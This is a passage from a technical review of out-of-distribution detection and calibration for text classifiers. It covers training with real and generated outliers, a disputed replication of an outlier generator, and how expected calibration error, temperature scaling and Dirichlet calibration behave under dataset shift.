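Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy −log p(y | x), where y is the correct label. An outlier x̃ has no correct label. Outlier exposure therefore gives it the uniform distribution as a target, with a probability of 1/K for each of the K labels, and adds the cross-entropy between that target and the classifier's output:

L = E_ID[ −log p(y | x) ] + λ · E_out[ −(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x̃) ]

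E_ID is the average over ID texts, and E_out is the average over outliers. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count and is often 1.

Suppose there are five labels, and the classifier gives an outlier a probability of 0.96 for one label and 0.01 for each of the other four. The penalty is −(log 0.96 + 4 log 0.01) / 5 = 3.69. It is lowest, at log 5 = 1.61, when each label gets 0.2. The gradient of the penalty with respect to logit k is p(k | x̃) − 1/K, which here is 0.76 for the top logit and −0.19 for each of the others. Training therefore lowers the top logit and raises the others, and the gradient is zero when the output is uniform.

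Some methods instead maximise the entropy of the output, −Σₖ p(k | x̃) log p(k | x̃). This has the same optimum but corrects confident mistakes more weakly. In the example, the gradient on the top logit has a magnitude of only 0.18, and it shrinks towards zero as the confidence approaches 1.

The classifier needs outliers only during training. Afterwards the score is usually still MSP, which should now be lower for unfamiliar text.

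Training with outliers depends on whether a classifier that learns to be less confident on one set of outliers is also less confident on different ones. Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, tried Wikipedia text as the outliers for BERT classifiers that had to detect held-out classes in four datasets, including news stories and tweets that express emotions. The average AUROC rose from 71.1 to 74.6. The gain may be small because a classifier can learn to recognise encyclopedia articles by their style and lower its confidence only on those. It could then remain overconfident on outliers in other styles, such as an airline customer's request for a meal voucher. Researchers who generate outliers therefore usually want texts that resemble the in-distribution data but belong to none of its classes.

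### Generators trained against a discriminator

Zheng and colleagues generate outliers for intent classifiers with a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator produces artificial examples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The generator learns through small changes to its output, which tokens do not allow. Zheng and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder as well. Its encoder compresses each request into a vector called a latent code, and its decoder turns the code back into text. The generator turns random noise into latent codes, and its training has two conflicting goals:

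- The codes should resemble those of real requests closely enough to fool the discriminator.
- A separate intent classifier should be unable to choose a label for the decoded text, so that its output is close to uniform.

If both succeed, the result looks like a supported request but has no recognisable intent.

The experiments used CLINC150 and Chinese requests to Bixby, Samsung's assistant. The Bixby tests included two kinds of OOD text, unseen intents that resemble the known ones, and chit-chat or nonsense. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100 for a convolutional network, an older design than BERT, with MSP as the score.

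| Outliers used in training | CLINC150 | Bixby, unseen intents | Bixby, chit-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 72.7 | 88.4 |
| ID texts with about half the words replaced at random | 94.0 | 73.2 | 96.3 |
| Generated | 95.4 | 73.8 | 98.5 |
| Generated, with unlabelled user messages also training the autoencoder | 95.8 | 75.9 | 98.6 |
| The unlabelled messages themselves | 93.5 | 33.7 | 92.8 |

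The generated outliers helped in every test, and classification accuracy on the supported CLINC150 requests rose from 92.6% to 93.3%. But random word replacement, which needs no generator, achieved about half of the improvement in the first two columns and more than three quarters of it on chit-chat. On the unseen Bixby intents, which Zheng and colleagues chose to imitate the requests their real system receives, the generated outliers added only about one point.

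In the last row, using unlabelled messages directly as outliers reduced the AUROC on unseen Bixby intents to far below chance. These messages include many supported requests, so the loss trains the classifier to assign low confidence to texts it should accept.

In *OodGAN*, Marek, Auvray and colleagues (2021) generate the tokens directly, without the autoencoder. Their generator learns by reinforcement. It writes a whole sentence, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that earned high rewards. A discriminator rewards sentences that look real, and an intent classifier rewards those it cannot label. When Marek and colleagues added the two rewards together, the generator tended to repeat a single sentence, so they alternated between the rewards instead. They also filtered out duplicates and sentences too similar to the ID data. One sentence generated for an assistant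 that handles alarms, reminders and weather was "Add day at workout please".

On the ROSTD dataset, training with generated outliers raised AUROC from 97.6 to 99.0 and lowered FPR95 from 8.1% to 2.6%. The effect on CLINC150 was much smaller, with AUROC rising from 90.9 to 91.2. Marek and colleagues claim a 28% relative reduction in FPR95 on CLINC150, but their baseline is another outlier generator. The reduction was 7% compared with the same classifier trained without outliers.

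### A disputed replication

The other generator was Marek and colleagues' reimplementation of Zheng and colleagues' model, based on the paper's description. On CLINC150 it led to an AUROC of 88.8 and an ID accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 95.4 and 93.3% in the original. Marek and colleagues blamed the autoencoder, which they say reproduced only 0.37% of the tokens correctly. At that rate the decoder's output would be almost unrelated to the original requests, but the figure may be a proportion (37%) misprinted as a percentage.

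Two of the three original researchers, Zheng and Chen (2022), replied in *Accuracy on In-Domain Samples Matters When Building Out-of-Domain detectors* that the main fault was probably a poorly trained classifier. A simple convolutional network classifies over 93% of the supported requests correctly and BERT classifies 97%, and in their experience more accurate classifiers usually detect OOD requests better. They also suspect that too many of the generated outliers expressed supported intents. Marek and colleagues trained the intent classifier first and then kept it fixed, whereas the original model trains it together with the generator. Zheng and Chen say that when the classifier is fixed, its signal can end up having no effect on the generator. They add that plain MSP reached 92.9 in their experiments without any outliers, which is better than OodGAN did with them.

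Before Marek and colleagues added any outliers, their classifier had an accuracy of only 89.0% and an AUROC of 90.9. A weak classifier explains this low starting point, but not why outliers from the rebuilt generator then lowered the AUROC by two points. Bad outliers are a better explanation for that drop, whether the autoencoder or the fixed classifier was responsible. Oddly, ID accuracy with the rebuilt generator was exactly 88.00% on both CLINC150 and ROSTD, although without outliers it had been 89.0% on one and 99.1% on the other. Zheng and Chen have published their code, but Marek and colleagues told them that their own code was part of an internal codebase and could not be shared, so outsiders cannot find the cause.

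### Editing texts and mixing embeddings

An easier way to make an outlier is to alter a real ID text. In phrase replacement, a language model rewrites part of a request. "Book a flight to Oslo" might become "Book a table in Oslo", which is a useful outlier for an airline, or "Book a flight to Rome", which is an ordinary booking. In *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers check 1,000 outliers made this way, and up to 39% still expressed a supported intent.

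Another method avoids words altogether and mixes the embeddings hᵢ and hⱼ of two ID texts from different classes:

h̃ = θ · hᵢ + (1 − θ) · hⱼ, with θ between 0 and 1

The mixed embedding lies on the straight line between the two original embeddings, ideally in the empty space between classes, but it may land in a third class. If three classes have their centres at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), the point halfway between the outer two is the centre of the middle one. When Lang and colleagues plotted mixed embeddings for BANKING77, some fell inside clusters of supported requests.

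Both methods helped slightly on CLINC150. Lang and colleagues trained BERT on a quarter of the intents and added an extra class for the outliers. Their F1 score for unsupported requests is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of unsupported requests that the detector flags). Phrase replacement scored 93.4 and mixed embeddings scored 93.3, compared with 91.8 for a similar detector trained without outliers.

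Two groups hide words instead, but choose them in opposite ways. In *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) hide the words that receive the most attention in the encoder, one at a time, until the text's Mahalanobis distance exceeds the largest distance among the ID training texts. The remaining text has the style of an ID text but lacks the words that reveal its label. They then fill some of the gaps with random words. In *Pseudo-OOD training for robust language models*, Sundararaman, Mehta and Carin (2022) keep the keywords and hide other words at random. They then train the encoder to move the damaged text's embedding away from the original's.

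Kim and colleagues combined their outliers with the margin loss of Zhou and colleagues, which pulls each class into a compact cluster, and gave the outliers a cluster of their own. They also tested the margin loss alone, which shows what the outliers added. The table gives AUROC, with FPR95 in brackets, for RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance as the score.

| ID → OOD | Cross-entropy only | With margin loss | With margin loss and outliers |
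|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 → unsupported requests | 97.6 (12.7) | 97.6 (11.2) | 97.7 (12.3) |
| News Category → held-out classes | 79.8 (68.7) | 80.2 (66.2) | 81.8 (65.5) |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 64.6 (93.5) | 90.2 (60.2) | 92.8 (36.8) |

The outliers made almost no difference on CLINC150 and only a small one on the news classes. With Yelp as the OOD data, the margin loss produced most of the gain in AUROC, although the outliers reduced FPR95 considerably further. But an SST-2 classifier labels most Yelp reviews correctly, so rejecting more of them is not clearly an improvement.

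Kim and colleagues also used their outliers with a loss that pushes the output towards a uniform distribution. In their table, this raises AUROC from 95.2 to 96.9 on a smaller version of CLINC150. However, the baseline figure matches their MSP result, while the other figure uses Mahalanobis distance. With Mahalanobis distance in both cases, AUROC rises from 96.8 to 96.9.

Sundararaman and colleagues had mixed results with BERT on three datasets of requests to assistants. Compared with Mahalanobis distance after ordinary fine-tuning, their method raised AUROC from 76.9 to 81.1 on STAR and from 73.1 to 74.1 on FLOW, and left it at about 99.5 on ROSTD. On FLOW, the false positive rate at 90% recall worsened from 63.8% to 69.3%. They also train BERT to predict hidden keywords, so the outliers may not account for all of the gains.

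### Steering GPT-2 towards another subject

Rawat and colleagues have a language model write new texts. Their method, PnPOOD, has four steps:

1. Take the first two tokens of a random ID text. For one post about computers, these are "This article".
2. Collect a list of words from an outlier domain. For science, the list includes "astronomy", "atom" and "climate".
3. Have GPT-2 continue from the two tokens while a technique called Plug and Play Language Models steers it. The technique adjusts GPT-2's internal activations as it writes, so that words on the list become more likely, and leaves its weights unchanged. In this example, GPT-2 wrote about a study of the Earth's climate.
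4. Convert each generated text into a BERT embedding and measure its distance from the centre of the ID embeddings. If 95% of the ID texts lie within a distance d of the centre, keep only generated texts whose distance is between d and d + T.

Rawat and colleagues set T to 10, which gave the best detection. If d were 12, they would keep texts at distances between 12 and 22. The filter is meant to remove texts that are really ID and texts too remote to teach the classifier much. It is imprecise, because 5% of the ID texts lie beyond d. It also discards any text about another subject that lies within d, even though such a text may be one of the most instructive.

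They trained the classifier with the generated texts and a loss that pushes its output on them towards uniform. As a comparison, they trained the same classifier with real posts from the science and religion newsgroups as outliers, because they were concerned that a general corpus of books might overlap with the ID data. The AUROCs on 20 Newsgroups were:

| ID → OOD | No outliers | Real outliers | Generated outliers |
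|---|---|---|---|
| Computers → sports | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Computers → politics | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Sports → computers | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Sports → politics | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Politics → computers | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Politics → sports | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Generated outliers did best on every pair and gave a slightly lower calibration error, but real outliers alone produced nearly nine tenths of the average gain. Generated outliers were substantially better than real ones only for the classifier trained on sports. On three of the other four pairs the difference was 0.01 or 0.02, and Rawat and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs. The pattern was similar when they trained on film reviews and tested on image captions from the Multi30K dataset, where the AUROC was 0.54 without outliers, 0.81 with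 real ones and 0.84 with generated ones.

The baseline was also weak. The classifier was an LSTM, and without outliers it assigned only 46% of the computer posts to the correct group, compared with 73% for sports and 65% for politics. The confidence of such a classifier is unlikely to be informative, so there was plenty of room for improvement. When Baran and colleagues later tested RoBERTa on the same six pairs, plain MSP averaged 0.93 without any outliers and beat PnPOOD on four of them. The two studies prepared the data differently, so the comparison is only indicative, but it suggests that a better encoder can help as much as a good set of outliers.

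Training with outliers can also make an error worse. A classifier trained on computer posts was tested on two posts about trucks, which this version of the dataset counts as sports. Its confidence on a post about faulty headlights fell from 0.59 without outliers to 0.26 with real ones and 0.19 with generated ones, as intended. The other post was about replacing springs but contained email addresses at apple.com, and confidence rose from 0.65 without outliers to 0.84 with real ones and 0.98 with generated ones. Rawat and colleagues believe that words such as "apple" misled the classifier.

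### Prompting for unseen classes

PnPOOD requires someone to choose an outlier domain. In their method, CoNAL, Xu and colleagues leave that choice to a language model, prompting GPT-3 to extend the list of known labels. When they held out sadness from a set of emotions, the suggestions included despair, disappointment and curiosity. They remove synonyms of the known labels, along with the true name of the held-out class, so that the test is not too easy. They then prompt a smaller model, GPT-J, with one example from each known class to generate a text for one of the new labels. The examples demonstrate the right style, and the new label is supposed to supply the new meaning.

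Training BERT with 100,000 generated texts per dataset and a milder loss than the one used in outlier exposure raised its average AUROC from 71.1 to 79.4. The best earlier method tested reached 73.9. The gain was largest on TREC-10, a set of questions, where AUROC rose from 76.6 to 90.8. On TACRED, where the classifier identifies the relation between two names in a sentence, it rose from 46.3 to 50.9, which is still no better than chance. Only part of the benefit came from asking for new labels, since the average was still 77.9 when GPT-J's prompt contained examples but no new label.

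Even a generator with 125 million parameters produced useful outliers, although a bigger one helped noticeably on some datasets. Generating 1,000 texts was enough to improve a combined measure of accuracy and detection on all four datasets.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) applies the same idea with newer language models and extends it to classifiers used in training and monitoring language models. It reports much lower false positive rates than earlier detectors, down to zero on some dataset pairs. A perfect score is less impressive when the OOD texts come from a very different dataset, since even a frozen RoBERTa can achieve it.

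### When an outlier is really in-distribution

The main risk of generating outliers close to the ID data is that some of them will be ID themselves. Xu and colleagues inspected 400 of the texts they had generated for AG News. Only 41% belonged to new classes, while 50.5% belonged to classes the classifier was already trained on.

Suppose that one kind of text is equally common among the ID training texts and the outliers, that there are five labels, and that λ is 1. The loss is then lowest when the correct label has a probability of 0.6 and each of the others has 0.1, which is halfway between the two targets. A perfectly fitted classifier would be less confident on these texts, which harms detection, but it would still predict the correct label.

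Real classifiers can lose accuracy too. When Xu and colleagues trained on their generated texts with the outlier-exposure loss, accuracy on the known classes of TREC-10 fell from 96.6% to 71.3%. TREC-10 has about 2,800 training questions, so the generated texts outnumbered them by more than 35 to 1. Many valid ways of asking a question probably appeared only among the outliers, and the classifier learned not to favor any label for them. Two further experiments support this explanation. Accuracy on TREC-10 fell as the number of outliers grew, and the accuracy loss on AG News rose to more than 35 percentage points as Xu and colleagues shrank the training set.

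Their remedy is a loss that demands less. Let c(x) be the MSP of a text. For each pair of an ID text x and an outlier x̃, the added penalty is

max(0, c(x̃) − c(x))

An outlier with a confidence of 0.7 adds nothing to this loss when compared with an ID text at 0.9, whereas outlier exposure would keep pushing the outlier's confidence towards 1/K. If the outlier is really an ID text, the classifier can remain almost as confident about it as about other ID texts. Accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points on every dataset with this loss.

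Which loss is better depends on how clean the outliers are. These are the average AUROCs over the four datasets:

| Outliers | Outlier-exposure loss | Milder loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| Texts generated for new classes | 76.0 | 79.4 |
| Real texts from the held-out classes | 96.7 | 88.0 |

The milder loss works better with generated texts but much worse with genuine outliers. No developer has the outliers in the last row, since they come from the classes that the detector will face. Their results show how much generated outliers could still improve.

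Lang and colleagues change the labels instead of the loss. Their classifier has K + 1 classes, and the usual practice is to give every outlier a hard label, with a probability of 1 for the extra class. They replace it with a soft label that depends on the outlier's neighbours. If l(xⱼ) is the original label of training text xⱼ, written as a list of K + 1 probabilities, the new label of an outlier x̃ is

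l_soft(x̃) = α · l(x̃) + (1 − α) · Σⱼ aⱼ · l(xⱼ)

The weights aⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for texts whose embeddings are more similar to the outlier's. Lang and colleagues set α to 0.11, so the soft label depends mostly on the neighbours. Suppose an outlier made from a flight booking has 60% of its weight on booking requests, 20% on cancellations and 20% on other outliers. Its soft label is 0.53 for booking, 0.18 for cancellation and 0.29 for the extra class. Two output layers then refine these labels during training, each trained on a mixture of the soft label and the other layer's prediction.

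The table gives the F1 score for unsupported requests on BANKING77 with each of four sources of outliers, when a quarter of the intents are known. A similar detector without outliers scored 84.6.

| Source of outliers | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from other corpora | 14.9 | 22.1 |
| Latent codes, following Zheng and colleagues | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Phrase replacement | 87.1 | 89.8 |
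| Mixed embeddings | 84.9 | 91.5 |

Mixed embeddings were barely better than no outliers with hard labels but the best of the four with soft labels, as one would expect if many of them had fallen among supported requests. Soft labels did not improve every result. With three quarters of the intents known, they reduced the F1 score for phrase replacement from 72.0 to 69.0, although overall accuracy rose slightly.

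Training with the outliers in the first two rows gives far worse results than training with none. The classifier learns the extra class from its training examples, and an unsupported banking request may not resemble either a sentence from another corpus or a decoded latent code. Zheng and colleagues' outliers had improved detection when they were used only to lower the classifier's confidence, so the same outliers can help or harm detection depending on how they are used in training.

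Using soft labels also assumes that a text whose neighbours have supported intents probably has one too. This fails for the outliers a developer needs most. For example, a request for a meal voucher written in the style of a booking may have mostly bookings as neighbours, and its soft label would then train the classifier to treat it as a booking.

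## Measurements of calibration under shift

Training with outliers lowers a classifier's confidence on some texts, so it can change how well that confidence matches the classifier's accuracy. A calibrated classifier is right nine times in ten when its confidence is 0.9. With such a classifier, an airline could send every request with confidence below 0.8 to a person and estimate how many of the rest it would misclassify. That estimate holds only if the classifier stays calibrated when the texts change.

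### Expected calibration error

The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | acc(b) − conf(b) |

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 100 reviews:

| Bin | Reviews | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
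|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | 60 | 0.9 | 48 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 40 | 0.6 | 28 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10. The classifier is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one. If all 100 reviews shared one bin, the average confidence would be 0.78, the accuracy 0.76 and the ECE only 0.02. Because ECE depends on the bins, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses it only as a secondary measure.

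A classifier can have a low ECE and still not be useful. If half of all reviews are positive, a classifier that answers "positive" every time with a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out this weakness in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and also report the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right label, 0 for the others). The Brier score penalises uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones.

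### The same classifier on a different stream

A classifier's calibration depends on the texts it is measured on. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) defines calibration relative to a joint distribution of predictions and correct labels, and stresses that the choice of distribution is crucial.

Suppose the airline's classifier gives every supported request a confidence of 0.9 and labels 90% of them correctly, so its ECE is zero. Then half of the incoming requests are for meal vouchers and other things it has no label for, and it gives those a confidence of 0.9 too. If each of them counts as an error, accuracy falls to 0.45 while average confidence stays at 0.9, so the ECE rises to 0.45 even though the classifier has not changed. If a tenth of the requests were unsupported, the ECE would be 0.09. Anyone who reports an ECE "under shift" therefore has to say what was in the test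 stream.

Counting unsupported requests as errors is a choice. Fully OOD inputs have no true label, so Ovadia and colleagues plot the classifier's confidence on them instead of computing an ECE. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) sets a target probability of 1/K for each of the K labels on such inputs, as outlier exposure does.

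With five labels, a classifier that meets the uniform target has a confidence of 0.2 on requests it always gets wrong, so its ECE on those requests is 0.2. No softmax classifier can do better on them, because its top probability cannot fall below 1/K, where K is the number of labels.

### Good calibration without detection

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated under a background shift and still give no sign of the shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* points out that the classifier's confidence stays high because its answers are still right. The paper calls MSP a "calibration method", which can mislead, because MSP is a score that can be computed whether or not the classifier is calibrated.

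Detection can also succeed when confidence on OOD texts is far too high. Kong and colleagues compare two hypothetical classifiers that both give two ID texts confidences of 0.9 and 0.95. The first gives two OOD texts 0.8 and 0.85, while the second gives them 0.1 and 0.15. Both classifiers have an AUROC of 1, but a threshold of 0.5 flags both OOD texts with the second and neither with the first.

Kong and colleagues conclude that AUROC is the wrong measure and replace it with the average F1 score over thresholds from 0 to 0.5. On this measure, the overconfident classifier scores 0 and the other scores 0.773. But a developer could catch every OOD text with either classifier by setting the threshold just below the ID confidences, for example at 0.88. Their measure matters most to someone who must use a fixed threshold or reads the confidence as a probability.

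### Temperature scaling and the order of the scores

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax:

p(y = k | x) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The developer chooses the T that makes the probabilities best fit a labelled validation set. A T above 1 lowers confidence. With two labels whose logits are 4 apart, the MSP is 0.982 at T = 1 and 0.881 at T = 2. Changing T doesn't change which label has the largest logit, so accuracy stays the same. In a test on ID data in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, from 0.100 to 0.026 on a set of science questions, while accuracy stayed at 88.7%.

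With two labels, temperature scaling cannot improve detection by MSP. Let g be the absolute difference between the two logits. Then

MSP = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

For any fixed temperature T above zero, the MSP rises as g rises, so changing T doesn't change how the texts rank by MSP. AUROC depends only on this ranking, so it stays the same. FPR95 also stays the same, because the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID texts moves with the scores.

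With three or more labels, the MSP depends on several differences. If dₖ is the amount by which the logit of label k falls short of the top one, then

MSP = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−dₖ / T))

where the sum covers all labels except the top one. Here are two requests to the airline, with logits for booking, cancelling and changing a seat:

| Request | Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
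| Cancel a flight and change a seat on another | (0, 10, 9) | 0.731 | 0.537 |
| Meal voucher | (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.452 |

At T = 1, the MSP depends mostly on how close the second-highest logit is to the highest. The two are close for the supported request, so its MSP is lower than the unsupported request's. A high temperature gives more weight to the labels ranked below the second, which reverses this order. The reversal helps detection here, but it would hurt if the two requests' logits were swapped.

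The two-label proof also requires every text to have the same temperature. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) sets a separate temperature for each input, so its method can reorder texts even with two labels. The language models it studies classify a text after reading labelled examples in the prompt. A small network uses the model's confidence and accuracy on those examples to predict the probability that the model's next answer is right, and sets the temperature to match. On tasks that the network had not trained on, this lowered the average ECE of Phi-4-mini from 18.3% to 6.1% and that of Gemini-2.5-flash from 12.2% to 4.5%, with different ways of picking the examples. These are not results under shift in the usual sense, though, because each prompt contains labelled examples of the task.

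Dirichlet calibration is more flexible. It takes the logarithms of the classifier's probabilities p, passes them through a linear layer and applies the softmax again:

q = softmax(W · log p + b)

Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is zero and W has 1/T along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In general, W and b contain K² + K numbers for K labels, which is 30 for five labels and 22,650 for the 150 intents of CLINC150. The method penalises large off-diagonal entries of W to limit overfitting.

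Dirichlet calibration can change how texts rank by MSP even with only two labels, because the bias term b can favour one of them. If b halves the odds of "positive", a review with a probability of 0.8 for "positive" drops to an MSP of 0.67, while one with 0.75 for "negative" rises to 0.86. The predicted label can also change, since a review with 0.6 for "positive" becomes "negative".

### PnPOOD's calibration figures

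Rawat and colleagues report ECE for PnPOOD, their method of training with outliers generated by GPT-2, before and after Dirichlet calibration. With computer posts as ID and sports posts as OOD, ECE was 0.56 after ordinary training, 0.33 with real outliers and 0.32 with generated ones. Dirichlet calibration lowered these figures to 0.41, 0.28 and 0.26. Most of the improvement therefore came from training with outliers of either kind, and generated outliers were hardly better than real ones.

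They do not say whether ECE covers the ID posts, the OOD posts or both, and the answer determines what the improvement means. Their other results offer some clues:

| ID → OOD | ID error rate | 1/K | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, generated outliers | ECE, generated outliers and Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers → sports | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Computers → politics | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
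| Sports → computers | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Sports → politics | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Politics → computers | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Politics → sports | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The ECE figures almost certainly cover more than ID posts. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which cannot exceed its error rate. After ordinary training, the ECE exceeds the ID error rate in all six rows, and for sports it is nearly three times as large. On ID posts alone, only severe underconfidence on correct answers could produce this, but Rawat and colleagues set out to correct overconfidence.

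The last column looks more like the average confidence on OOD posts, which equals ECE when every answer counts as wrong. If a classifier with K labels had learned the uniform target perfectly, its average confidence on these posts would be 1/K. All six values are 0.06 or 0.07 above 1/K, whether the classifier has three, four or five labels. This pattern is suggestive, but it does not rule out a mixture of ID and OOD posts.

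If this reading is right, the fall from 0.56 to 0.26 means that the classifier became less confident on posts about other subjects. The outlier-exposure loss trains it to do this, and the AUROC already reflects much of the change. The figures would then not measure whether the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy on computer posts, which a developer would want to know before relying on it.

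### New texts with the same labels

ECE is easier to interpret when the shifted texts have correct labels. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks and tested them on a second dataset for each task, with the same answer format. They went from SNLI to MNLI for inference between sentences, from pairs of Quora questions to pairs of tweets for paraphrases, and from SWAG to HellaSWAG for choosing the most likely continuation of a sentence. HellaSWAG was designed to be hard for pretrained models. The table gives the results for RoBERTa in per cent, averaged over five runs.

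| ID → shifted | Accuracy | ECE, ID | ECE, shifted | ECE, shifted, temperature scaling | ECE, shifted, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MNLI | 91.2 → 78.8 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Quora → Twitter | 91.1 → 86.7 | 2.3 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | 82.5 → 41.7 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 2.1 |

Calibration got worse on every shifted dataset, but the drop in accuracy did not predict by how much. RoBERTa lost 12 points of accuracy on MNLI and remained fairly well calibrated, whereas on Twitter it lost only four points and its ECE quadrupled.

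Temperature scaling brought ECE below 1% on all three in-distribution datasets but did little on Twitter and HellaSWAG, because a temperature chosen on one dataset may not suit another. For RoBERTa, the best temperature was 1.16 on SNLI and 1.25 on MNLI, close enough that a value chosen on one also suits the other. But it was 1.10 on SWAG and 2.77 on HellaSWAG, and a developer could find the HellaSWAG value only with labelled examples from that dataset.

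Label smoothing instead changes the training targets, giving the correct label 0.9 and dividing the remaining 0.1 among the other labels. This almost removed the calibration error on HellaSWAG, but it raised the ID calibration error on SWAG from 1.8% to 8.8%. Lowering a classifier's confidence everywhere improves calibration where it is often wrong but worsens it where it is usually right. Image classifiers show a similar trade-off. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), a training loss with label smoothing gave the best calibration under shift on six of eight datasets before any later correction, but often at the expense of ID calibration.

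Ovadia and colleagues had already found that, on images, a temperature chosen on ID data works for small distortions but fails as the distortion grows. On advertising data, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score under shift than no correction at all. Their text experiment trained an LSTM on ten of the 20 newsgroups and mixed posts from the other ten, or sentences from a news corpus, into the test stream. Temperature scaling did not noticeably increase the classifier's uncertainty on the unseen newsgroups. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked best and was the only method that consistently gave less confident predictions on those posts than on ID posts.

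Not every fine-tuned encoder has the low ID calibration error that Desai and Durrett report. On 15 of the 20 newsgroups, Kong and colleagues found that replacing a small convolutional network with BERT raised accuracy from 83.9% to 87.4% but also raised ECE from 4.0% to 9.5%. They attribute the higher ECE to a large network overfitting a small number of labelled examples. This could explain why the two results differ, since their classifier had about 7,000 training posts and SNLI has several hundred thousand training pairs.

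Kong and colleagues' remedy is to train BERT on two kinds of artificial embedding. The first kind lies very close to a training text and has a slightly mixed label, which should improve ID calibration. The second lies further away, in the direction that increases the loss most, and a penalty keeps the classifier's confidence on it low. With all 20 newsgroups as ID data, training on both kinds lowered ECE from 11.6% to 4.4%. With SST-2 as OOD data, it raised their threshold-based score from 21.7 to 63.9, compared with 43.9 when the more distant embeddings were left out.

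Kong and colleagues state that temperature scaling cannot improve calibration on OOD data, but in their results it raised the threshold-based score on all six OOD tests, for instance from 21.7 to 32.6 on SST-2. The score uses only thresholds up to 0.5, so lowering all confidence values can raise the score even if ID and OOD texts are no easier to tell apart.

### Classifiers built from large language models

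Newer work mostly adapts large language models, and calibration still gets worse as the test data moves further from the training data. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on school science questions, then tested them on other school questions and on undergraduate chemistry and physics. Every method was worse calibrated on the undergraduate questions. These tests are multiple choice, with different options for each question, and the undergraduate questions are also harder.

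Several such methods are Bayesian, meaning they average over many plausible sets of weights instead of using one. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports that a Laplace approximation, which estimates uncertainty in the weights after training, had the lowest ECE on ID data and under small shifts. Estimating this uncertainty during training gave a lower ECE on three of the four distant subjects, but the ECE there was still between 11.1% and 16.5%. This ranking may not hold generally. On the science questions, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* measured an ID calibration error of 0.319 for the Laplace method with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.026 for temperature scaling.

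*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tests "decision models", which are used without fine-tuning on the task. They take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. The task was to label social-media posts from ten datasets as joy, sadness, anger or fear. Without any training on these datasets, the decision models had ECEs of 0.088 to 0.098, compared with 0.129 to 0.134 for encoders fine-tuned on the same dataset as the test posts and 0.195 to 0.226 for encoders fine-tuned on a different one. A temperature chosen on the encoder's fine-tuning dataset roughly halved the error in the last group, to between 0.10 and 0.12.

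The comparison between the encoders and the decision models is not entirely direct. Piccolo and colleagues trained the encoders with a loss that gives some classes extra weight, which can distort the probabilities. Perhaps nobody outside the companies that train the decision models knows which texts count as in-distribution for them.

Large models are not always better calibrated than encoders. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), specialised BERT classifiers with at least six layers had ECEs of 0.027 to 0.033, compared with 0.085 to 0.185 for prompted language models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The encoders were trained on the task, so this result mainly compares calibration on ID data.

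A language model's probabilities also depend on how the researcher extracts them. A label such as "card declined" consists of several tokens, and its score can be the sum or the average of their log-probabilities. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) compared two adapted versions of the Mistral language model, BioMistral and an instruction-tuned model, on biomedical texts. With sums, BioMistral had an ECE of 0.063 to 0.117, and the instruction-tuned model had an ECE of 0.196 to 0.270. With averages, the ranking reversed in all six matched comparisons, although accuracy hardly changed.

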